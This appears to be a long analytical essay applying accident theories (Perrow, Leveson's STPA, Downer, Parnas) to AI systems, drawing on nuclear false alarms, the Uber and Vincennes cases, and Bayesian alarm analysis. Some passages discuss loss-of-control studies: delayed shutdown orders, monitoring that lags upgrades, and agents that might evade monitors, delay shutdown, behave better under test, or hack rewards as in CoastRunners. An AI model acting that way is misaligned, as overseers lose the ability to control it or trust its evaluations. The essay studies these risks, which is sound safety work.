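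*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares these categories with real cases. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman on a public road in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian. Uber expected the software to make mistakes, so it had put an operator in the car, but the operator was looking at a phone. Managers could check afterwards how operators had behaved but rarely did, and investigators criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the driver could have overridden the system but had come to rely on it too much, an example of automation bias.

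Raji and Dobbe concluded that the 2016 categories put too much weight on the designer's choices. Accidents also happen because people make mistakes in building and maintaining a system, or do not use safeguards. Raji and Dobbe added that a small group of developers should not decide alone what counts as safe. In one of their cases, Netflix's own objective conflicted with its customers' interests. Subscribers sued over the exposure of their viewing records, which the company had used to improve its recommendations.

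The criticism is strong in the Uber and Tesla cases, since better software would have been only one way to prevent those deaths. It is weaker in the Netflix case, because Amodei and colleagues had explicitly treated privacy as a separate problem. Dobbe later made a similar complaint about the International AI Safety Report in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025).

The 2016 definition covers a misaligned optimiser, whose designers wanted one thing and got another. Some later writers use "accident" more narrowly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates accidents from misuse, in which people do harm deliberately, and from misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly acts against its developers' intentions. This excludes harm caused by a scheming AI. It also excludes harm caused by a careless company, because the definition assumes that developers follow reasonable safety practices.

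### What Perrow and nuclear writers count

Perrow defines accidents, including system accidents, as events that begin with a failure and damage at least a subsystem. Leveson and colleagues object that, read literally, this definition counts only damage to the system itself, so a plant could kill hundreds of people without having an accident if its equipment kept working. The definition also excludes harm done by a machine whose parts all work.

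Writers on nuclear war usually classify events by how a weapon comes to be fired. Accidental use follows a malfunction or mishap, without anyone deciding to fire. Unauthorised use is a deliberate launch by someone without the authority to order it, which a single operator at Malmstrom could have carried out in 1962. Inadvertent use is an attack that leaders order because they misunderstand the situation, for instance after a false alarm. People do not apply these terms consistently, and many would call a war that began with a false alarm accidental. But the distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A coded lock can stop an unauthorised launch but not an attack ordered by a misinformed president who has the code.

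### Accidents as inadequate control

Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, defines an accident as any undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss. The people with a stake in the system decide what counts as a loss, which might be a death, pollution, a failed mission or a nuclear war. The definition includes losses that somebody caused on purpose, as in sabotage.

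Leveson's theory of why accidents happen is called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It starts from constraints that keep a system safe, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. An accident happens when people and machines do not enforce these constraints well enough, which Leveson calls inadequate control. She counts training, regulation and workplace culture as means of control, along with locks and software.

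Anyone or anything that controls a process acts on a model of the process's current state, and accidents often happen because that model is wrong. In one of Leveson's examples, a Navy pilot followed a test plan by aiming a dummy missile at the aircraft in front and firing. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead. The pilot and the software both did what they were supposed to do, but apparently nobody knew that the software would choose another missile if the selected one was badly placed.

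### A hazard analysis step by step

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is Leveson's method for finding such problems before they cause harm. In 2005 the US Missile Defense Agency used it to look for ways its new defence system might launch an interceptor by mistake. Leveson could not publish the real design, so she explains the analysis with a fictional system. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) divides the method into four steps, which apply to Leveson's example as follows.

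1. **Name the losses and hazards.** A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions. Here it is an inadvertent launch. Turning the hazard round gives a constraint, that the system must not launch an interceptor unless there is a real threat.
2. **Draw the control structure.** This shows who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. Operators enter commands into a fire control computer. The computer sends the launch station a command called "Fire Enable", after which the station will accept orders to fire. The station reports its status to the computer.
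3. **Find the unsafe commands.** For every command, analysts ask what would happen if nobody gave it, if somebody gave it in the wrong situation, if it came at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and if it lasted too long or not long enough. "Fire Enable" is unsafe if the computer sends it when there is no threat.
4. **Work out how each unsafe command could happen.** The analysts look for scenarios that would lead the computer to send "Fire Enable" with no threat present, or the station to act on it.

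Leveson gives three such scenarios. In one, an operator has switched off every setting that marks an old radar track as inactive. The computer therefore still treats the track as active, and if somebody enters the command to fire freely by mistake, the computer enables the launch station even though there is no target. In another, the crew is testing the system with a simulated interceptor. If the launch station is then connected to live interceptors, the computer takes a moment to register the change and might send a test command to real weapons in the meantime.

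In the last scenario, the computer sends "Fire Enable", learns that the target is friendly, and sends "Fire Disable" on a different channel. If the first message is delayed and arrives second, the station stays enabled. An engineer who knew of this problem could number the messages so that the station ignored old ones. Slow equipment might cause this scenario, but the other two can happen without a broken part.

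### Why Leveson rejects both older theories

Leveson and colleagues think Perrow and the high-reliability researchers both wrongly assume that accidents come from parts or people that fail. They see this assumption in the dispute about backups, where each side was right about its own examples. The high-reliability researchers studied aircraft carriers, where overlapping checks catch one person's random error in a loosely coupled system. Perrow was writing about design errors in tightly coupled systems, where a backup may have the same error.

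They reject Perrow's pessimism because engineers can choose designs that are easier to control. They object to the high-reliability school because few organisations can copy its methods. A company that keeps changing its technology cannot have near-complete knowledge of it. Safety also usually competes with other goals. Before the shuttle Columbia was lost, for example, NASA gave shuttle staff screensavers that counted down the seconds to the deadline for completing the space station.

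They therefore prefer to model each organisation separately. In their model of NASA's planned return to the Moon, trying to speed up development improved the schedule by less than 2 percent, because hurried engineers had to redo more work. It also made the spacecraft much less safe. These results depend on the researchers' assumptions about how engineers respond to pressure.

STAMP, like its rivals, is hard to test, because after any accident an investigator can say that control was inadequate, since otherwise there would have been no accident. STPA is easier to test, because people can check whether it finds problems in advance. Mylius describes a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects behind at least four earlier major incidents. Google judged that an analysis done in time would probably have prevented those incidents. This is encouraging,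 but the company made the judgement in hindsight.

### Nuclear command and AI companies

In her 2019 paper, Leveson credits the absence of accidental nuclear explosions to conservative engineering, which used simple mechanical safeguards without software. She writes that this is also mostly why the "few false alarms" of the past 50 years did no harm. That is too generous to the engineers, because people also had to improvise, as they did with the car on the runway at Volk Field. For future command systems, she recommends removing unnecessary complexity, using as little software as possible, and leaving out AI, since nobody can show that it is trustworthy enough. She also wants designers to assume that an enemy will get into the system and to make sure the intruder cannot do harm there.

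Several researchers have since applied her method to advanced AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses it to sort the causes of losing control of an AI system, with an intelligence agency's chat-monitoring agents as the example. Mylius used it to check a published safety argument about an AI research assistant and found causes of failure that the argument had not made explicit, such as managers delaying a shutdown to finish urgent work.

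In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied an imaginary AI company whose own agents write code for it. They built the example from public documents and compared three methods.

- A review of published safety policies produced about 50 points to check. For example, the policies name someone who can expand the use of an AI system, but nobody who can restrict it.
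- STPA identified several unsafe commands, including an order to shut down an agent that comes too late. The safety team might need too long to approve it, or the warning might be waiting in a queue.
- A method called FRAM looked for ways that ordinary work could weaken safeguards without anything failing. A company might upgrade its agent overnight while its monitoring is still set up for the old one. Reviewers who read an agent's explanation alongside its code may also end up checking the code against the explanation, when they should be judging it independently.

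Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm that any of this happens in a real company, and a role missing from the public documents may exist internally. They also used language models to suggest many of the scenarios. Their results are therefore a list of possible dangers for companies to check, which they deliberately left unranked. FRAM assumes that people and machines are all doing their best, which is false if an agent is trying to evade its monitors.

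### Official definitions

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, gave "accident" its own heading in its *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition*. But its *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) divides events into incidents, which cause harm, and hazards, which could cause harm. The most severe incidents are "disasters". According to *Name it to tame it*, experts and officials spent more than 18 months on the definitions.

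The OECD's definition of an AI incident, reproduced by the blog beSpacific, covers any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to certain harms. These are injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal protections, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Because "use" counts as well as "malfunction", the definition includes harm from deliberate misuse and from systems that work exactly as designed. The definition is closer to Leveson's than to Perrow's. In the OECD's terms, a near-miss would be a hazard. The British trade association techUK quotes the OECD's definition of a serious hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or AI disaster".

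The European Union's AI Act sets a higher threshold, defining a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A near-miss falls outside this definition, so companies don't have to report one as a serious incident.

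### Two events under each definition

The agent that circled for points was playing CoastRunners, and OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) made it a standard example of a badly chosen reward. According to the text archived in the AI Incident Database, the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. But the agent had learned what its training rewarded. As DeepMind (2020) pointed out, the rewards for hitting targets made going in circles the best policy.

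| Definition | NORAD's test data, 1979 | The boat-racing agent, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Outside its scope, because the computers did not learn | Wrong objective and unexpected result, but no real harm |
| Perrow | An accident if false output counts as damage, and a system accident if nobody had anticipated the interaction | Neither an incident nor an accident, because nothing failed |
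| Nuclear writers | None of the three, because nobody fired; a launch in response would usually count as inadvertent | Does not apply |
| Leveson | A hazard without a loss, unless the alert itself counts as one | Inadequate control of training, with no loss except wasted work |
| OECD | Probably outside its scope, because programmers wrote the rules | Not an incident, because it did none of the listed harms |

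Sagan called the 1979 alarm a normal accident, but this is doubtful under Perrow's definition, because NORAD officers had foreseen the danger of testing on live computers. The exact route the test data took to the warning screens may still have surprised everyone.

The boat agent harmed nobody, yet the AI Incident Database lists it as an incident. Anyone who counts incidents in the database is therefore using a broader definition than the OECD's. The entry also gives the timing as "post-deployment", although this was a training experiment in a video game.

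### Disagreements that remain

Some of the disagreement disappears once people state their definitions. If a misaligned optimiser killed people, Amodei and colleagues could call it an accident, and so could Leveson. *The AI Risk Spectrum* would class it as misalignment, and Perrow's definition would cover it only if something had also failed. People using different labels could still agree about what happened and how to prevent it. Similarly, the 1979 alarm is a near-miss if only a nuclear attack counts as a loss, but an accident if the unnecessary alert counts too.

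Perrow and Leveson would still disagree about how many dangerous interactions people can find in advance. Leveson's interceptor scenarios show that analysts can find some before a part breaks. But nobody can show that they have found them all, and Perrow thought designers would always miss some.

Agreeing on definitions does not settle where developers should put their effort either. Amodei and colleagues looked for solutions mainly in objectives and training, while Raji and Dobbe looked more to companies and the people affected by their systems. At Uber, either a better program or an attentive operator might have prevented the death, so the sensible focus depends on which of the two a company can improve more reliably.

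The dispute about misaligned optimisers also remains unresolved. STPA can show that a shutdown order might arrive too late, whatever the cause, but not whether an AI system would try to delay it or how good it would be at doing so.

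## Whether complexity and tight coupling describe learned systems

Perrow's prediction depends on whether a system combines interactive complexity (unforeseen effects between parts) with tight coupling (too little slack to stop trouble from spreading), not on which failures people call accidents. Maas and others assumed that many AI systems have both properties. Whether a learned system has them depends more on what people connect it to than on the model itself.

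### Opacity and complexity

Bianchi and colleagues call today's AI highly complex, citing OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and internal workings that are very hard to understand. Perrow used the term differently, for systems with many interacting parts. As the sociologist John Downer (2010) points out in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, even a sheet of advanced composite material is "simple" in Perrow's sense, because it has few such parts.

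At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck, an indicator light misled the operators and a tag hid another light. Each of these had its own function. A model's parameters have no individual functions that could fail, so a wrong answer is not a combination of separate failures. The engineers of the larger system see one part producing a bad output. By this standard, a single model that nobody can interpret is opaque but not complex.

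Perrow's definition also partly supports the other side. His signs of complexity include processes that people only partly understand, such as the reactions in chemical and nuclear plants. A trained model resembles such a reaction because operators cannot easily predict how it will respond when something near it changes. Opacity therefore adds to the complexity of a system with many parts, but it is not enough to make a system complex.

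Machine translation shows that complexity and tight coupling can change independently. Older programs worked in steps, such as identifying parts of speech and then replacing words, and each step had its own checks. In newer programs, one network does everything. Bianchi and colleagues say this increases complexity because the checks are gone. In Perrow's terms, there are now fewer parts to interact, but people can no longer catch an error between steps.

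Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, object to treating a large model as one component, because it combines a vast number of components, inputs and human decisions. This fairly describes how people make a model. But a decision made during training can leave a mistake in the model, which is a different kind of failure from parts breaking down together while the model is running.

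Interactions appear when engineers join learned parts. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an image-captioning system in which one part detects objects, another writes captions and another ranks them. Small errors in each can add up to a bad caption. Nushi and colleagues trained a simple decision tree to predict the kinds of error, which suggests that people can foresee some interactions even between opaque parts.

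Learning can also create unexpected interactions. Adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings while running a machine, sometimes worked steadily for a long time and then suddenly began to oscillate. During steady operation, a controller received too little varied information to keep its settings accurate, and they drifted. The oscillation supplied the missing information, and the controller settled down again. No part had broken, and designers could not predict the problem because it arose only with the real machine attached. This is much closer to what Perrow meant by complexity than a large number of parameters is.

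### A chatbot, an agent and many agents

Williams and Yampolskiy list four things that determine whether people can intervene in time: how soon an output takes effect, how well people can see the system's state, how closely they watch it, and whether they can correct a mistake. These are a good guide to coupling. Three common arrangements differ on them, and so fall at different positions on Perrow's chart.

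| Arrangement | Interactions | Coupling | Nearest neighbour on Perrow's chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot whose answers a person reads before acting | Mostly linear, since one output goes to one reader | Loose, because the reader can check the answer or ignore it | Most manufacturing |
| An agent that can use tools, such as running code or sending payments | Complex, because its actions change the files and messages that it works from later | Loose if a person approves its actions, tight if they take effect at once and nobody can undo them | Universities if loose, chemical plants if tight |
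| Many agents acting on each other's output | Complex, because a mistake can circulate and return in another form | Usually tight, unless they work in separate copies that people combine later | Nuclear plants |

How tightly coupled the chatbot is depends on what its reader does. Bianchi and colleagues mention an automatic translation that turned "good morning" into "attack them" and led to an innocent man's arrest. The system had slack, because the police had time to ask someone who knew the language, but they did not use it. Perrow would probably have called this a component failure, since one wrong output led to harm in an obvious way.

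An agent's position on the chart can change without any change to its model. Bianchi and colleagues consider a self-driving car that takes instructions through a language model connected to its brakes and steering. They suggest a screen that asks the passenger to confirm each operation, which would loosen the coupling. This works for a change of destination but not for emergency braking, because the passenger would have too little time to answer.

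A system of many agents can be complex without being tightly coupled. The programs that made competing edits to Wikipedia interacted in ways their makers had not planned, but people could restore an earlier version of a page. Trading programs are also complex, but they are more tightly coupled. They can complete thousands of sales before anyone understands what is happening, which leaves people almost no time to stop a mistake from spreading.

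### Three attempts to apply the theory

Williams and Yampolskiy came closest to a method for measuring coupling and complexity. They propose scoring each from 1 to 5, but their worked examples use words such as "low" and "moderate", which a table converts into a risk of a system accident. They chose the ratings themselves, and they call the difference between linear and complex interactions "ultimately subjective".

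Williams and Yampolskiy tried the method on a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, on HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users manipulated into producing hate speech in 2016. Tay received the highest rating, "catastrophic", although Microsoft could switch it off with no practical loss. The rating is so high because they define coupling by the number and strength of a part's connections and score time separately. Tay had many connections on a social network, but it had more slack than the rating implies.

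For the Roomba, they estimated that even someone with full control of its movements could do only a few hundred dollars' worth of damage. They later added a footnote about a similar robot that had caught a sleeping woman's hair, and paramedics had to free her. The case shows how easily a rating can miss a harm that the raters have not imagined, though one case cannot refute the method. They left testing the method on real applications to later work.

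Bianchi and colleagues argued that a normal accident involving AI is "only a matter of time". They considered the models of their day loosely coupled, because few systems joined models together, but expected this to change. They also added two properties to Perrow's. Availability means almost anyone can obtain and run a model, whereas very few people can build a reactor. Incompleteness means a model works only up to a certain level of accuracy, and perhaps not at all in a new setting.

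Both additions are useful, but neither is a reason to expect failures to combine. Most of the paper's examples involve one bad decision that people acted on, as when an automated system in India refused food rations to a man who then starved. The paper does not measure coupling or complexity, or estimate how soon the accident should come, so its forecast is as hard to refute as Perrow's.

Kroll and colleagues use Perrow more selectively. Their title refers to a common score for a model's accuracy and to Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), which blamed car makers for dangers that the industry attributed to drivers. They argue that safety belongs to the whole system of people, organisations and machines, so a high accuracy score cannot establish that the system is safe. They accept Perrow's point that parts can together cause a disaster even when each works correctly, but they reject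 the idea that disasters usually come from interactions nobody could have foreseen. In the cases they discuss, people mostly knew of the hazards and did not act.

That puts Kroll and colleagues nearer to Hopkins than to Perrow, and Perrow's reply about hindsight applies to them too. They draw lessons from well-known cases and measure nothing. They acknowledge that evidence is short, and that little research has tested whether the documents companies now write about their models make anyone safer.

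### Downer's epistemic accidents

On 28 April 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the aircraft. Boeing had designed the metal skin so that any tear would open one small panel and release the pressure safely. Engineers also believed that no crack could grow from invisible to dangerously long between inspections. But tiny cracks around a row of rivets had suddenly joined into one.

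Boeing had pressurised a test section of fuselage 150,000 times, twice as many as it expected in an aircraft's life, and no major cracks appeared. But the test section was new, properly glued and in a dry laboratory, while the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and had flawed glue that let in Hawaii's salty air. The engineers had based both the design and the test on the assumption that the number of flights mattered most, so the test could not expose their mistake.

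Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one caused by a reasonable but false belief about a technology. He thinks such accidents are as unavoidable as Perrow's normal accidents, but they differ in other ways.

| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Several ordinary faults that interact | A mistaken belief, perhaps only one |
| Most likely in | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Very innovative systems |
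| Likely to happen again in the same way | No, because the combination is so rare | Yes, until someone corrects the belief |
| What engineers learn | Little, since they already knew that valves stick | A good deal about the technology |

Image classifiers fit the second column well. Williams and Yampolskiy report that Ilyas and colleagues argued that classifiers rely partly on patterns people cannot see. The patterns are real and help to identify objects in other collections of images, so a test on more images appears to confirm that the classifier recognises what people recognise. Someone can then alter the pattern so that the classifier mislabels a picture that looks unchanged. As at Boeing, the test relies on the same assumption the designers made. The mistake also recurs, and researchers learned from it to train classifiers that ignore such patterns, though these are less accurate.

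The failures of a single model therefore fit the concept of an epistemic accident better than that of a normal accident. But Downer's definition requires that people had good grounds for the belief that proved wrong, and this often does not hold for AI. Boeing's engineers had decades of research on metal fatigue, whereas AI developers often know that they have no theory of how a model will behave in a new setting. If they release the model anyway and it fails, they took a known risk rather than acting on a well-founded belief.

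Kroll and colleagues describe an American program that chose patients for extra care by using past medical costs as a measure of illness. Black patients had spent far less than others with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated how ill they were. Hopkins's explanation, a failure of management, fits this case better than Downer's. One false assumption caused the harm, as in Downer's theory, but the developers were already worried about bias, and comparing costs with actual illness would have exposed the problem.

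Downer admits that people can dispute any particular example of an epistemic accident. His theory also assumes that the thing under test does not react to the test. This is true of aluminium when engineers test it for cracks, but a misaligned optimiser might behave better when it recognises a test.

### Parnas's objection after millions of uses

Parnas (1986) argued in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* that the software could not be trusted because it would have had no trial in actual use. He also distrusted AI programs built by trial and error, so learned systems should have worried him even more, because training is trial and error on a far larger scale. But many learned systems do get a trial in actual use, because people use them millions of times in the conditions they were built for.

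Suppose that one version of a chatbot answers 10 million requests without a certain kind of serious failure. If those requests are a fair sample of later ones, and people would have noticed any such failure, the developers can be 95 percent confident that it happens in fewer than about three in 10 million requests. This holds however many inputs are possible, so Parnas's objection fails for ordinary requests.

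The same record provides little evidence about rare situations. Suppose the chatbot always fails in a situation that comes up once in 100 million requests. There is about a 90 percent chance that this situation does not come up in the first 10 million requests. Over a billion requests, the developers should expect about ten failures. Failures are even harder to predict when conditions change, because earlier requests are no longer a fair sample of new ones.

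Parnas's contrast between bridges and software also partly holds for neural networks. Most calculations inside a network are continuous, like the bending of a bridge, so his point about separate digital states does not strictly apply. But changing a single pixel can change some classifiers' answers, and testing a classifier on two similar pictures does not guarantee its result on a picture between them.

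His other reasons apply to some learned systems more than others. Users look for weaknesses in a public chatbot, as Tay's did, but its developers can study the attacks and repair it. An agent that depends on other companies' tools does have the problem he describes, because different teams keep changing its separate parts. His objection would apply fully to a learned system for detecting a nuclear attack, since it could be trained only on simulated attacks and false alarms.

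### What copying makes easier and harder

AI developers have some advantages that reactor engineers and missile-warning officers lacked. NORAD could not make its suspected chip fail again. Developers who have saved a model, its input and the replies from its tools can replay a failure thousands of times, changing one detail at a time. They can test a repair on a copy before anyone uses it. If a new version behaves badly, they can go back to the old one, although this does not recover money an agent has already spent.

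Recording every number that a model calculates is much easier than working out what the numbers mean. Automatic explanations help in some cases. In an experiment by Das and colleagues, a simulated household robot explained its failures correctly about 90 percent of the time, which helped inexperienced users correct them. But Williams and Yampolskiy warn that a wrong explanation can be worse than a plain alarm, as with the conflicting gauges at Three Mile Island. Companies also keep poor records of their choices. Kroll and colleagues note that programming tools save each version of the software automatically, but people often record the reasons for a change in scattered notes or not at all.

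Copying also spreads mistakes, because every copy of a model has the same flaws. Scharre gave a similar warning about identical weapons. In 2024 a badly formatted update to a widely used security program stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets. That program followed written rules, but a faulty update to a popular model could spread in the same way. A correction spreads just as quickly, so copying makes repair easier once someone has found the fault.

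The speed at which AI models are replaced may be the more serious disadvantage. In *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, Downer (2019) attributes the safety of airliners largely to tens of millions of flights in aircraft of very similar design. Because manufacturers changed their designs so little, what they learned from one crash still applied to the next aircraft. AI companies may replace a model within months, and evidence from millions of uses of the old model may not hold for the new one. Developers can rerun their old tests, but these cover only known failures.

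### How to measure the two properties

People cannot test Perrow's theory on AI until they agree on how to rate a system's complexity and coupling. They disagree even about his own examples: Perrow considered assembly lines loosely coupled, but Downer calls them tightly coupled.

Coupling is easier to measure than complexity. For each harmful action, researchers could compare how long people need to notice and stop the action with how long it takes for the damage to become irreversible. The coupling is tight if an agent can permanently delete a database in five seconds and its supervisors need ten minutes to stop it, but loose if the deletion takes effect a day later.

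Researchers could test for complexity by inserting faults on purpose. Some software companies already do this to see whether their services recover, a practice Kroll and colleagues describe as "chaos engineering". Suppose an agent causes harm in 1 percent of runs when it is given a false search result, and in 1 percent when it is given an out-of-date file. If the two faults do not interact, inserting both should lead to harm in about 2 percent of runs. If harm occurs in 30 percent of runs instead, most of the danger comes from the interaction. Engineers should write down their predictions first, so that they can tell which interactions surprised them. A system with 100 possible faults has 4,950 pairs, which is manageable, but 161,700 groups of three, so some combinations would probably remain untested.

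The decisive study would first apply these measurements to many systems built on the same models, then count serious failures per million uses. If Perrow is right about AI, accidents with several interacting causes should be more common in the complex and tightly coupled systems, even when the model is the same. If Downer's account fits better, failures should cluster around new models and new settings, recur in many copies, and become rarer as developers correct their beliefs. Companies would have to share records of uneventful use as well as incidents.

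## Whether people or machines should judge an alarm

When a warning system reports an attack, a person or a program has to judge whether the attack is real. Either can make the mistake of responding to a false alarm or ignoring a real attack. How much to trust an alarm can partly be calculated.

### How likely an alarm is to be real

Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, gives the chance that an alarm is real:

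(d × p) ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the chance of an attack on a given day, d is the chance that the system detects an attack, and f is the chance of a false alarm on a day without one. Nobody knows the true values, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose satellites detect 99 percent of attacks and raise a false alarm on 1 percent of other days. If the chance of an attack is one in a million a day, about 0.01 percent of alarms are real. If a crisis raises that chance to one in a thousand, about 9 percent of alarms are real.

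Now suppose that radar has the same error rates and also reports an attack.

| Evidence of an attack | Chance it is real on a calm day | Chance it is real in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites alone | 0.01% | 9% |
| Satellites and radar, with independent errors | 1% | 91% |
| Satellites and radar, when a tenth of the satellites' false alarms also reach the radar | 0.09% | 47% |

Satellites and radar both raise a false alarm on the same day about once in 10,000 days if their errors are independent. If the errors can share a cause, such as a faulty computer that handles both sets of data, this happens on about 11 days in 10,000. In a crisis, that increase is enough to make an alarm from both systems more likely false than real. Requiring both kinds of sensor to agree therefore protects against false alarms only to the extent that engineers have kept the two systems separate.

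### Why the same alarm is more dangerous in a crisis

Officers are right to take an alarm more seriously in a crisis. But about ten in eleven alarms from satellites alone would still be false, and people would be much more willing to act on them.

Procedures can add to the danger. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models how a false alarm could start a war between the United States and Russia. An appendix quotes the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence. Positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence warning, so in a crisis, when intelligence might already be positive, a single false sensor report could trigger one. With the numbers above, tension could replace the radar's confirmation only if it meant a 9 percent chance of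 an attack that day.

Blair also wrote that NORAD worried enough about sabotage to treat an unexplained sensor failure during a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack.

False alarms can also make later alarms more believable. During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition forces around Kuwait logged at least 60 false alarms of missile attack, according to the US Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*. These may have made attacks seem more frequent than they were, which would lead someone to set p too high when judging the next alarm.

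### How often American officers had to judge alarms

Marsh (1985) published NORAD's yearly counts of its telephone conferences in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School. A threat assessment conference is one level below a conference with the president.

| Year | Routine conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
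|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Over seven years, officers discussed 999 possible threats, about one every two and a half days. Marsh attributed the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference. The counts therefore measure how often officers had to take a second look rather than how often equipment failed.

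Hart and Goldwater counted four threat assessment conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, and Marsh's figures suggest the same number. Campbell's *Nuclear War and Computer-Generated Nuclear Alerts* (1985) and The Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War* both give five. Campbell's list includes the alarm of 6 June 1980, which the White House said did not lead to a threat assessment conference.

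### Models of accidental war

Marsh used these counts to estimate how long it might take for false alarms to cause a war under two policies. Under one, which she called launch on warning, a president could fire on the evidence of one kind of sensor. Six threat assessment conferences took place in what she counted as six years, giving one opportunity a year for an accidental war. She therefore put the expected wait for such a war at a year, or longer if the president declined to fire.

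What she called launch under attack required warnings of an attack from both satellites and radar. She calculated the wait for two false alarms to overlap as follows.

1. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and firing back takes at least three minutes.
2. The two false alarms must therefore overlap for at least three minutes, so the second has to start within 27 minutes of the first.
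3. If false alarms come at random, once a year on average, the chance of this is 27 minutes divided by the number of minutes in a year, or about 0.005 percent.
4. The expected wait is then at least 19,467 years.

Marsh's table actually covers seven years, and all six conferences took place in three of them, but this hardly affects the result. Her assumption that false alarms are independent affects it far more. If one in a hundred false alarms reached both kinds of sensor through a shared cause, the expected wait would be about a century. She also assumed that the country was at peace.

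Her estimates of the time available are more robust. A president who waited for both kinds of sensor would have roughly 13 to 20 minutes to respond to intercontinental missiles, but at most two and a half minutes, and possibly none, to respond to missiles from a submarine.

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) modelled a crisis. They found that leaders would have almost no time to decide unless they adopted launch on warning, and saw evidence that both superpowers expected to do so. They concluded from NORAD's data that a lengthy crisis would produce a false alarm serious enough to trigger an attack about half the time.

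Barrett and colleagues explain that the 50 percent estimate covers serious alarms that officers have not resolved in time, when a leader might be under great pressure to fire. It is not the chance of war, and it does not include the chance of a crisis occurring. Marsh had also criticised earlier work by Crissey and Sennott for counting every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, though officers settled nearly all of these by routine checks.

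The two results differ so much mainly because Marsh's longer wait assumes peacetime and two kinds of sensor, while Wallace and colleagues assumed a crisis and a quicker decision to fire. Neither result shows how well people would judge an alarm. Barrett and colleagues had no historical case of a leader facing such a false alarm in a crisis, so their model treated every probability of a launch from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. They found that the risk fell if leaders had more time to judge a submarine attack, or if forces spent part of the time at a lower level of alert. They wanted further study of how these measures would affect the risk of deliberate war before recommending them.

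### The case for people and the case for machines

Borning argued for human judgement on the grounds that in the known false alarms people had time to notice that something did not fit. Petrov, for example, doubted a warning because it showed only five missiles, and Bayes' rule shows why this was a good reason. Suppose one in a hundred real attacks would start with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few. If an alarm had a 9 percent chance of being real before the number of missiles was considered, seeing so few would lower that chance to about 0.2 percent.

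A programmer could have written Petrov's reasoning into the computer, but only if they had thought of it beforehand. People can use knowledge that nobody put in the specification.

Campbell explains why someone might still prefer machines. In the mid-1970s the American military removed about 5,000 people a year from nuclear duties, for reasons such as drug abuse, negligence and mental illness. Those who remained watched screens for hours in isolation, and often nothing happened for weeks. People also cause false alarms. On 20 February 1971 a NORAD operator mistakenly sent a genuine emergency message, with the correct code, ordering radio and television stations off the air. Finding and sending the code to cancel it took 40 minutes.

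These figures show that many people were unfit for nuclear duties, but not that they misjudged alarms. Campbell did not trust computers to replace them either, because no designer could prepare a program for every combination of unplanned events.

Even people who are fit for the job may accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. An officer with this bias repeats the machine's mistakes, so the officer's agreement adds little evidence that an alarm is real.

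### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats had attacked merchant ships. Its computerised combat system, Aegis, could track aircraft and automate much of the work of firing missiles at them. The crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and decided to fire about four minutes after it appeared on their radar. Two missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

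The official investigation found that Aegis had given the crew accurate data, which showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Investigators attributed the error to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack misread evidence that does not fit. Automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, is a poor explanation, because the crew would have done better to believe the altitude data.

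*Machine Failing*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, looks at how the system presented data. Its display had no indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to work this out by comparing altitudes taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had used earlier systems in the Vietnam War, had argued fiercely for an indicator during development.

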